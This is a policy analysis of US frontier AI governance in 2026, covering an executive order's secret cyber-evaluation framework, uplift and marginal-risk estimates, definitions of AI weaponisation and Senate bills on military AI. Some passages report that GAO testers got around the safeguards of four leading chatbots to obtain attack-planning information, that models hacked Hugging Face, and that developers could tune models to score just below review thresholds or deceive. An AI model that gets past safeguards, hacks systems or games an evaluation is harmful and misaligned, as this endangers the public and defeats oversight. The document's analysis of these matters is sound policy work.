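Under section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA's role raises the question of whether officials would use this access for attack as well as defence.

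Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Several critics think the arrangement amounts to one anyway. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published less than four weeks after the order, called it a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the later framework voluntary in name only. Newsletter writer hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points to incentives, arguing that a company that stays out loses influence over who gets early access and may invite harsher rules. These critics are right that a developer would be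 unwise to ignore the government. But the action against Anthropic relied on export controls, so it doesn't show that the testing scheme itself had become compulsory. It does show that section 3(c) offers a developer little protection, because the section limits only one of the government's powers.

Officials finished the framework for this scheme by the August deadline but didn't publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they went through it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies weren't allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they had been working largely from memory. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including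 which models it covered. That month the White House and leading AI companies published a separate voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

People briefed on the framework described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what counts as either. If so, the definition no longer depends only on capability. An open-weight model with the same hacking skills would be excluded because of how its developer releases it, even though its users can remove the safeguards. The "state-of-the-art" requirement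 is also a problem because a model can lose that status when a better one appears and still be just as good at breaking into hospital computer systems.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Developers can't argue publicly that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place without knowing where it is. Outside researchers can't check whether the tests measure anything an attacker would need. Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefings wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew little about.

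There are reasonable security grounds for keeping at least the tests secret. A published benchmark could show foreign laboratories what to train for, and a developer who wanted to avoid review could tune a model to score just under the threshold. The tests might also contain working attacks. The Congressional Research Service raises a related worry that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would attract attackers.

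None of this is much of a reason to hide the framework, which isn't classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Attackers would learn little from reading how long a review takes or how the government picks trusted partners. Even the threshold could probably be described in words without revealing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. As a compromise, it suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the process, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The public would still have to trust the result, but someone other than the NSA would have checked it.

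### When "cybersecurity" stands in for an argument

In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (October 2026), Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen warn that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". They welcome Congress's new interest in frontier models. But the bills they mention differ on who should be in charge: one would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt models, another would give a similar power to private actors, and a third relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Knowing that models are good at hacking doesn't settle who should hold these powers.

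Executive Order 14409 illustrates the danger of defining the problem as hacking. That definition makes it seem natural to give the decision to the NSA and to classify the tests. It also makes it easy to leave out biology without arguing that biological weapons matter less. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order, though it could have met the 2023 definition.

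The administration could reply that the danger is most advanced in cyber. CSIS agrees that cyber threats are arriving faster than others, because the whole operation takes place on computers and because developers can easily check whether code works, which makes coding skills easier to train. That is a good reason to start with cyber but not to cover only cyber, and it has no bearing on whether the public should be able to read the framework.

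### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Many developers have published their own definitions of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which tests frontier models, compares twelve companies' safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to take stronger precautions.

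To set a threshold, a company first describes a route to severe harm, such as a small group making a known biological weapon. It then works out what a model would have to contribute for the group to succeed, and tests its models for that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, protects the weights more carefully or delays the release. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level, and even during development for those that reach "Critical". The most common thresholds across the industry concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and Executive Order 14409 deals with only one of the three.

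The companies' thresholds for biological and related weapons differ in whom the model helps and what they compare it with, although they look similar at first.

| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Not specified |
| OpenAI, High | Novices making known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
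| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts making a new threat, or people of medium skill making a known one | Not specified |
| Meta | Several kinds of group, from small unskilled cells to well-resourced experts | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so better models from its rivals don't make its own look safer. Under a literal reading of Meta's word "uniquely", however, a Meta model would fall below the threshold if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

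### Measuring uplift

Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises the chance of success for someone attempting harm, or reduces the skill, time or money they need. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for producing live virus in a laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet.

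The 4.7 figure compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it doesn't mean that people with the model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. In an invented example where 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 47 to 90, or a success rate of about 34% with the model. If half the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply about 82% with the model. A policymaker who hears only "4.7 times" can't tell how many more people could do the task.

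A written protocol is also not enough to make a virus. CSIS describes a separate trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the whole series of steps. The two results are compatible, because a model may be good at explaining what to do without giving a beginner the manual skill the work requires. But a trial of that size could have missed a real effect, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

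Experts might gain more than beginners. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This required specialists, specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory. A threshold based only on novices would miss this kind of uplift, which is why Anthropic has another, CBRN-4, for help to moderately resourced state programmes.

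### A worked example of marginal risk

To get from uplift to marginal risk, one also has to know how many people will try and how much damage each success would do:

marginal risk = number of attempts × change in success rate × harm per success

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to shut down a hospital's computers, and that each success causes $50 million of harm. Without AI, 0.1% of the attempts succeed, which is one a year. A developer's new model would raise the rate to 0.3%, or three a year. The marginal risk is then:

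1,000 × (0.3% − 0.1%) × $50 million = $100 million a year

Now suppose that a rival's model, already available, gives the criminals a success rate of 0.25%. The new model adds only the remaining 0.05 percentage points:

1,000 × (0.3% − 0.25%) × $50 million = $25 million a year

The new model causes two extra successes a year on the first calculation and half a success on the second. If the developer's policy is to hold back any model that would cause at least one extra success a year, the choice of baseline alone decides whether it can release this one.

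Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for judging what a single release will change, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can do almost as well with another. But if everyone uses that baseline, small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Four developers could each release a model that raised the success rate by 0.05 percentage points, taking it from 0.1% to 0.3%. Each would add half a success a year and comply with the policy, but together they would add two. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's avoids this problem, but it may eventually treat nearly every model as dangerous, including ones whose withdrawal would make no difference.

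It is more reasonable to count a rival model as part of the baseline if its weights are open, because nobody can recall them. The developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards or switch it off, so the ability it gives criminals today may be gone next month.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which may be its least realistic part. If the new model made crime so much easier that attempts doubled to 2,000, there would be six successes a year instead of one. The model would have added five successes a year, but the formula gives two. The formula also leaves out attacks that defenders prevent by using the model themselves.

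The success rates are also hard to measure. If 0.1% of people succeed without the model, researchers would need 1,000 volunteers in that group to expect one success. With 153 participants in total, they would probably see no successes with or without the model, and would learn almost nothing about whether it had tripled the risk. Researchers therefore test easier steps, such as writing a protocol, and have to estimate how much these contribute to the final harm.

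### Mythos and later models

How much Mythos added to the danger depends on the same choice of baseline. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, discussed it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and left open exactly how far ahead Mythos was. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months. By July, OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Mythos had been exceptional in April, but by the summer more than one company had models with hacking ability of that general kind.

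Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had caught up with frontier models. He was discussing a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He agreed with what he took to be the warning's premise, that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. On that view, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos had become very small in about two months.

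Uren's conclusion is too strong. Bengio and colleagues had put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and even a gap of a few months matters if defenders use it. If defenders found a flaw with Mythos and fixed it before criminals had an equally good model, later open models couldn't exploit it on an updated system. How much Anthropic achieved by withholding Mythos therefore depends largely on how many flaws the companies with early access fixed in that time, and on how many hospitals and banks installed the updates.

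## Weaponisation: the rival definitions tested

On 4 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he was concerned about AI companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. A year earlier, a congressman had warned that America's adversaries "weaponize AI", referring to their conduct. A lawyer who specialises in armed conflict would instead ask whether an army had made the model part of its means of fighting. "Weaponisation" can therefore refer to a hostile user's conduct, a model's abilities or the way armed forces equip themselves, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

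### Hostile users, dangerous models and armies

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Adversaries Increasingly Weaponize AI* (2025) gives Congressman Andrew Garbarino's opening statement at a hearing that June. Garbarino, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said adversaries were using AI "to scale and more quickly develop attacks" on American citizens, businesses and government bodies. In this use of the word, weaponisation is an act committed by an enemy. Garbarino would probably not have said that an American cyber unit weaponised a model by using it in the same way.

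Later in the statement he spoke of enemies who "compromise and weaponize AI systems", soon after describing attackers who tamper with a model's training data. Corrupting somebody else's AI is a different act from using a model as one's own tool. He also said that phishing attacks had risen by nearly 1,200% since generative AI appeared in late 2022, but the figure doesn't show how many of those attacks involved AI.

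According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's (2026) summary of a later hearing, witnesses warned that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks and that China was working to acquire and replicate American AI. Copying a model isn't weaponising it even in Garbarino's sense, though the two complaints often appear together. Axios came closer to the second meaning when it wrote that American companies were releasing powerful models to everyone, including "adversaries who can weaponize those tools". The word "can" makes this a claim about what the models would allow.

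Michael used the second meaning outright. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he told a Washington Post event that companies should be careful with "their weapons, what they call weaponization potential of these models". His wording shifts from weapons to models that could become weapons. He also said that developers of models with a "weaponization capability" could let the government examine them for 30 days. Executive Order 14409 sets out that arrangement but refers to "advanced cyber capabilities".

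Michael had sounded more optimistic in May. Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026) reported that he and Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, thought such models could help defenders even more. The two positions are compatible, since finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting it and fixing it. But if the ability to find flaws makes a model a weapon, it is still a weapon when a hospital's security staff use it to repair their network.

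In the third use, armed forces weaponise a model by building it into the way they fight. Language models are already part of active military work in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep. A model that summarises supply reports for a general is in military use, but it is hard to call it a weapon unless it also helps to choose or strike targets.

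### Gupta and Reddie's definition

In *The LLM Mirage*, published in January 2026, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, tried to replace this loose usage with a definition that regulators could apply. It combines the first two meanings and draws on the law behind the third. Its parts are as follows:

- **Employment or capability.** A system qualifies if someone intentionally employs it for harm, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm.
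- **Harm.** This can be physical, digital or psychological. Digital harm includes destroying data, disrupting networks and disabling critical infrastructure. Psychological harm covers propaganda, deepfakes and disinformation on a large scale.
- **Decisive asymmetric advantage.** The definition also covers systems that could change the outcome of a war, for example by letting a smaller force neutralise a larger one.
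- **Material facilitation.** The system doesn't have to do the harm itself. It is enough that it materially reduces the skill, time or resources that someone else needs.
- **A limit.** The harm must be immediate or "achievable with low-resource modifications".

The limit protects research that could only remotely lead to a weapon. Gupta and Reddie's example is a model that monitors crops. Someone might eventually turn it into a system for finding military targets, but only after substantial retraining or a change to its design, so it doesn't qualify.

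The definition does not depend on a model's size or the computation used to train it, so a small system trained on carefully chosen data can qualify.

### The case against counting computation

Gupta and Reddie begin by arguing that American officials restricted AI because they feared its weaponisation, but never settled what weaponisation meant. This is only partly fair, since Executive Order 14110 named the harms it covered, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

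Gupta and Reddie next argue that computation filled the gap because it was administratively convenient. Officials came to treat a model's danger as proportional to the computation used to train it, a belief they call the "LLM Mirage" (LLM stands for large language model). They have better evidence for this step, because although the 2023 order named harms, its reporting duties in practice depended on a count of operations.

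They then argue that such a number is unstable. If officials haven't said which harm a threshold prevents, they can move it whenever they want to help an industry, and an argument about security becomes one about competitiveness. Their main example is the withdrawal of the January 2025 export rule. But Executive Order 14110 specified the harms it was meant to prevent, and President Trump still revoked it on his first day back in office.

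Any computation threshold set for frontier models would miss some small military systems. Ukraine's targeting models are about a thousand times smaller than a small language model. If a small language model has a billion weights, they have about a million, few enough to run on cheap hardware aboard a drone. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, labels the critical components of American and allied destroyers. In earlier work, Gupta and other colleagues showed how researchers could use it to reproduce a rival's image-recognition model with openly available tools, and a threshold would miss that model too.

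Small models can matter a great deal in war because they can lower the cost of destroying a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2,000 attack drone hits its target one time in ten, so each hit costs an average of $20,000. If a small targeting model raises the hit rate to one in two, a hit costs $4,000. A $4 million tank then costs 1,000 times as much as a hit, up from 200 times. Gupta and Reddie think this is a particular danger for the United States, which has invested heavily in aircraft carriers and other expensive equipment.

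This part of the argument is convincing for drones but much less so for hacking, where the most capable systems were frontier models such as Mythos, as supporters of computation thresholds would have expected. Gupta and Reddie do treat computation as relevant, alongside data and algorithms, but they want officials to test what a particular combination of the three can do.

### Benchmarks for weaponisation

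They propose benchmarks that each specify a dataset, a scoring method, the conditions of use and the hardware. A chemical benchmark would test whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, and would score the result for predicted toxicity and feasibility. A cyber benchmark would measure how quickly and how often a model produces working exploits in an isolated environment. For military systems, they suggest testing whether a model can recognise targets in overhead images when the sensors are degraded, or coordinate drones while some are being lost.

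These tests are designed to measure performance rather than knowledge. An existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists mainly of questions about hazardous subjects, which a model can answer correctly without being able to carry out the procedures involved. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the tests, and they would run in a secure, isolated computing facility so that companies wouldn't have to hand over their models. Chip makers seeking export licences would lend hardware for testing, and firms with large proprietary datasets would supply samples.

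The military benchmark shows how hard it is to turn a score into a definition. Gupta and Reddie would score target recognition partly by precision (the share of flagged objects that really are targets) and recall (the share of real targets that the model flags). Suppose that 20 of the 100 ships in a test are destroyers and the rest are civilian. In clear weather a model flags 25 ships, 18 of them correctly, so its precision is 72% and its recall is 90%. In fog it again flags 25 but gets only 10 right, so precision falls to 40% and recall to 50%. The model scores lower in fog, yet an army that relied on it would attack 15 civilian ships instead of seven. The system that does the least harm to bystanders can therefore score highest on a benchmark of military usefulness.

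Gupta and Reddie don't give a pass mark for any of the tests either. They want anyone deploying or exporting advanced capabilities to demonstrate that these "do not materially increase risk", so someone would have to decide what "materially" means. A government that wanted to help its chip industry could raise the permitted score as easily as it could raise a computation threshold. Gupta and Reddie accept that benchmarks won't remove politics and that developers may train their models to score well on the tests. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and to publish how they built the benchmarks, so that a change in the pass mark would at least be visible. That would improve on the unpublished threshold under Executive Order 14409.

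### Whether every leading model is a weapon

The capability clause is the most ambitious part of the definition, because it applies before anyone has done anything wrong. It may also apply to every leading model. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff got around the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and in less than 12 hours each model produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

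Usable information isn't quite the same as material facilitation. To show that the platforms reduced the skill or time required, GAO would have needed to compare them with a search engine or a library, as an uplift study does. But Gupta and Reddie count the autonomous discovery of software vulnerabilities as facilitation, and several leading models could do that by summer 2026. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a "low-resource modification". A jailbreak doesn't change the model, but it takes far fewer resources than retraining, so excluding it would be odd.

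Gupta and Reddie partly answer this by writing that a large general model used for benign purposes can escape the definition "when credible misuse scenarios are not present". That exception covers a large weather-forecasting model, but not Claude or ChatGPT, whose developers publish reports of actual misuse. Officials could set the benchmarks so high that only exceptional abilities counted, but frontier models would be the last to fall outside the definition.

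Gupta and Reddie could accept this result because they propose testing and graduated controls for such systems. A definition that covers all the leading models would mean testing all of them, not banning them. But the word "weaponised" would become less informative. If every frontier model already counts as weaponised when it leaves the laboratory, an official who announces that a terrorist group has weaponised one tells the public nothing new.

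The paper doesn't use the word consistently. In discussing the law of war, Gupta and Reddie write that a model can become a weapon through its "intentional development, modification, or deployment" to produce military effects. On that account Mythos isn't a weapon, since Anthropic didn't build it to produce military effects. Elsewhere they call systems with dangerous abilities "weaponizable", which is a better term. A regulator could keep both halves of the definition by calling a model weaponisable when it has the capability and weaponised only when someone uses it to cause harm. Michael's term "weaponization potential" would then be more accurate than his "cyber weapons", which would be wrong.

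### Logistics software and decisive advantage

The clause on asymmetric advantage extends the definition to systems that don't hurt anyone directly. Gupta and Reddie say the clause is meant to limit the definition to capabilities that could plausibly change the outcome of a war, leaving out routine commercial efficiencies. But they also say it makes the definition cover intelligence analysis, electronic warfare and "logistics optimization".

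An army could use a parcel company's route-planning program to get shells to a besieged town in two days instead of three, which may decide the siege. The same software would then give the company a routine efficiency and the army a decisive advantage, so Gupta and Reddie's distinction depends on the customer and the war. A tester could apply it to a particular use of the software, but not to the program alone.

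Gupta and Reddie explain asymmetric advantage as what allows a smaller force to neutralise a larger one. Read literally, this would cover a supply program used by a small country defending itself, but not the same program used by the large country invading it. The paper doesn't discuss this difficulty. Gupta and Reddie presumably don't intend the distinction, since they also call any model that shifts the balance between attack and defence a weaponised application. That wording treats both sides equally, but it brings back the problem of the parcel company, because better supply helps any army attack or defend.

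### Propaganda and psychological harm

Almost any upsetting message could cause psychological harm, so Gupta and Reddie try to limit the idea to systems that can produce propaganda, faked media or false information on a scale "designed to" provoke violence, interfere with important civic processes or imitate official messages.

These limits make sense for a campaign, because investigators can check how many messages the organisers sent, what the messages urged people to do and whether they pretended to come from a government. The limits work less well for a model, because a model that can write honest public notices in bulk can also write fake ones. "Designed to" describes the purpose of whoever runs the campaign, but the capability clause is supposed to apply even when there is no campaign. Imitating official messages can also be harmless, as when a town rehearsing for a flood sends its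 staff a mock evacuation order.

The definition also leaves out some serious harm. A stalker who uses a model to terrorise one former partner causes psychological harm in the ordinary sense, but not at scale. Gupta and Reddie say they are concerned with national security rather than broader civilian harms, so they may regard this as a matter for criminal law.

The paper sets no threshold for psychological harm, either in the number of people affected or in the strength of the effect, and none of the benchmarks it describes in detail measures propaganda. Evidence from real campaigns doesn't supply one either, because OpenAI could estimate the audience for the Russian and Iranian operations but not whether anyone changed their mind. Without a threshold, a government could call an opposition party's leaflets a weaponised use of AI because they disrupted an election. It would be safer to drop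 psychological harm from the capability clause and keep it for deliberate campaigns of deception or incitement.

### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

Gupta and Reddie base their definition on international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. They contrast it with domestic statutes that define a firearm by its mechanism, as something that will "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". On their reading, the test under humanitarian law is effects and use, so code can be a weapon just as a rifle can.

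They rely on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break international law.

The treaty doesn't define these terms, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains how lawyers usually understand them. A weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, which are acts of violence against an adversary. Some states also count cyber operations as attacks if they delete data or stop a network from working, even without physical damage. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A method is a general way of using either, such as sending drones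 in swarms.

Buchan applies the middle category to AI systems that advise soldiers. It excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate, but includes Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, even though people make the final decision to strike. By the same reasoning, the route-planning program would probably not need review, because it has no part in choosing or striking targets. The law is therefore narrower here than the definition Gupta and Reddie build on it. It is also narrower on propaganda, because a false news story isn't an act of violence.

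States define a weapon in different ways. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, collected several of their definitions in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006).

| State | What counts as a weapon | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | An instrument of combat used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten, including targeting devices | Use |
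| Belgium | Any weapon, munition or explosive designed to put people or equipment out of combat | Design |
| Norway | A means of warfare particularly suited for use in combat | Suitability |
| United States (proposed wording) | Any device with an intended effect of injuring, damaging, destroying or disabling people or property | Intended effect |

Only Norway's wording comes close to a test of ability, and even that is limited to things "particularly" suited to combat, which a general-purpose model isn't. Under the American wording, Mythos as Anthropic made it would not be a weapon, because it isn't intended to disable property. It could become part of one if a cyber unit adapted it for attacks. Michael's description of Mythos therefore went beyond the wording his own department's lawyers had proposed.

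### What an Article 36 review examines

In the review the ICRC sets out, reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits the particular weapon, as one prohibits poison. If none does, they apply the general rules. For example, the state must be able to direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. If no rule covers the case, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions to its use.

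A weapon can pass the review and still be used unlawfully. Suppose an army's lawyers approve a hacking model for use against enemy command networks, and a unit then uses it to attack a civilian hospital's records. The attack would be illegal, but the approval might have been correct. According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, the law in such a case prohibits that use of the weapon rather than the weapon itself.

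Much of this supports Gupta and Reddie. The ICRC says that a weapon's legality "does not depend solely on its design or intended purpose", but also on how the state expects to use it. Legal reviews cover off-the-shelf products, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) applies this to software, which needs a review when a state acquires it for use in conflict, even if its makers had no military purpose. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) go further in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, writing that AI "is not a category of weapon" but a set of techniques, and that the lawfulness of many military AI systems depends more on the circumstances of use than on their inherent characteristics. Legal reviews do not count the operations used in training.

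The law gives much less support to the capability clause. Article 36 covers what a state would do with something it is developing or buying, not what a product on the market would let a stranger do. The duty falls on the state, so Anthropic didn't have to review Mythos before releasing it, and a criminal who misuses a model is outside the scheme. The Lieber Institute says cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict are also outside it. Most important, reviewers consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" and may ignore the possible misuses that Gupta and Reddie's clause relies on. According to the ICRC's commentary, a state doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused.

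Article 36 also looks ahead, since a state must begin its review while it is still studying or developing a weapon. The law is therefore concerned with foreseeable effects as well as past ones. But these are the effects of a use that the state itself has in mind, so the review is closer to a judgement about how the state plans to use the weapon than to a test of what the weapon can do.

The law also sometimes goes by what a weapon is designed to do rather than by its effects. The customary rule on blinding lasers, as the ICRC records it, applies to weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. An army may keep a laser rangefinder that could also blind someone, because it is designed to measure distance. A rule that followed the logic of the capability clause would have restricted the rangefinder too.

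There is no international body to settle what counts as a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some states proposed one when drafting the 1977 protocol, but the idea found little support, and Article 36 left weapons reviews to each country. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. The United States, which isn't a party to the protocol, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means and methods of warfare in general.

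The law of war is therefore a good source for the half of the definition about intentional employment, at least by states. It also supports the claim that neither physical form nor computation decides what a weapon is. For the capability half, Gupta and Reddie would do better to draw on the reasoning behind dangerous-capability tests, which are meant to show what strangers could do with a model.

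General-purpose models also complicate the reviews. Buchan argues that a state must review an existing system again if the state's obligations under international law change or the system changes materially, as when someone modifies defensive software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks. A frontier model may need no modification to switch from defence to attack. A soldier can ask it to repair one network and then to break into another. Goussac and Liivoja recommend that reviewers identify the conditions under which a system is lawful to use, instead of giving a single verdict on its design. An army could then approve the model for repairs and require a separate review before anyone used it to attack.

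## Military use: when armed forces use a model

Most of what an army does with a general-purpose model resembles the work of any large organisation. Suppose a brigade obtains one. A clerk uses it to draft the leave roster, and a quartermaster uses it to plan fuel deliveries. An intelligence officer has it summarise intercepted messages, and a cyber team asks it for a way into the enemy's radio network. Later, the model analyses drone footage and recommends ten vehicles to attack. Finally, someone connects it to an armed drone and lets it pick a vehicle and fire.

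These uses can be ordered by how many human decisions separate the model's output from the use of force. Dozens of people act between a leave roster and a shot. There may be only one officer between a recommended target and a shot, and in the last case there is nobody. The order is rough, since fuel deliveries can decide a battle and a cyberattack can shut down a power station without anyone firing. But it helps in comparing definitions, because they start to apply the word "weapon" at different points along it. Lawyers conducting Article 36 reviews, for example, begin at about the point where software recommends targets.

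### Two Senate bills

Two Democratic senators proposed rules for the American armed forces in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. The Senate referred both bills to its Armed Services Committee.

The US Senate bill S. 4656 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon could not develop, buy, field or use such a weapon unless it fell under an exception. The main exception is for supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. These systems could fire at missiles, vehicles and other military objects, but not at people.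 For a weapon outside the exceptions, the defense secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. The bill would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, and would place restrictions on using it to track or profile Americans at home.

The bill also has a category of "high-consequence" applications, which includes AI that supports lethal targeting and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. The Pentagon would have to test these applications and review their legality. An official of at least under secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would then have to approve them in writing. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category. The bill therefore closely controls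 target recommendation without calling the model a weapon.

S. 4656 would require a company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model to report a theft of the weights within 72 hours. The company would have seven days to report worrying behaviour by the model, such as deception or a marked increase in hacking ability. These duties depend on the contract, so they would apply even if the military used the model only for paperwork, such as a clerk's leave roster.

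S. 4697 mostly regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The Pentagon would have to name a commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, limit each weapon to a set time, area and group of targets, and keep records that investigators could check. Three senior officials would have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A drone that lost contact with its operator could not choose new targets.

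The outright bans in Schiff's bill apply to the Pentagon's AI in general, including software for logistics and intelligence. The department could not use AI to infer someone's religion or emotional state, for example, or to take humans out of decisions critical to a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. However, the bill exempts "cyberspace capabilities" from these bans and from most of its other rules. That is a large gap, because the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos are what have most alarmed officials. Gillibrand's bill would require approval from near the top of the Pentagon before a frontier model could be used to attack an enemy's network.

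### A model that only identifies targets

The definition of an autonomous weapon in S. 4697 covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. A model might watch drone footage and mark on a map every vehicle it classifies as a rocket launcher. The model can't fire. An officer chooses which vehicle to hit, and a gun crew carries out the attack.

Under Gillibrand's wording, the model isn't an autonomous weapon, because it would have to both select and engage targets. Under Schiff's wording, identifying targets is enough. The model must still be part of a "weapon system", a term that neither bill defines. A model running on a laptop at headquarters might not qualify, but the same model built into an armed drone almost certainly would.

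S. 4656 would control this model more tightly than Schiff's bill, even though its definition is narrower. Section 10(e) of Schiff's bill exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets from the rules on design, advance approval and prohibited uses. That leaves chiefly the testing in section 6, which includes realistic trials and quarterly checks of cyber security. S. 4656 doesn't call the model a weapon, but would treat it as high-consequence once it supported lethal targeting. The model would then need testing, senior approval and notice to Congress.

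A model can also easily lose the exemption in Schiff's bill. If a programmer adds a feature that ranks the launchers by urgency, the model does more than identify targets, and the full set of rules could apply.

The word "or" in S. 4697's definition of an autonomous weapon matters more for an ordinary heat-seeking missile. A pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile then engages it without further human involvement. Read literally, the bill makes this an autonomous weapon even though a person picked the target. It excludes mines and munitions that an operator steers by hand, but not missiles that steer themselves. The missile also fits the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets a person has already selected. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from advance review only if they can't function as autonomous ones, and few guided weapons could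 meet that condition under the "or" definition.

Schiff probably didn't intend his bill to class "fire and forget" missiles as autonomous, because its other clauses use "select and engage". S. 4656 avoids the problem by listing "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous. Replacing "or" with "and" in Schiff's definition would take the missiles out of the autonomous category with little downside. His bill already classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it identifies potential targets and a person makes the selection.

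### The Pentagon directive and a definition by behaviour

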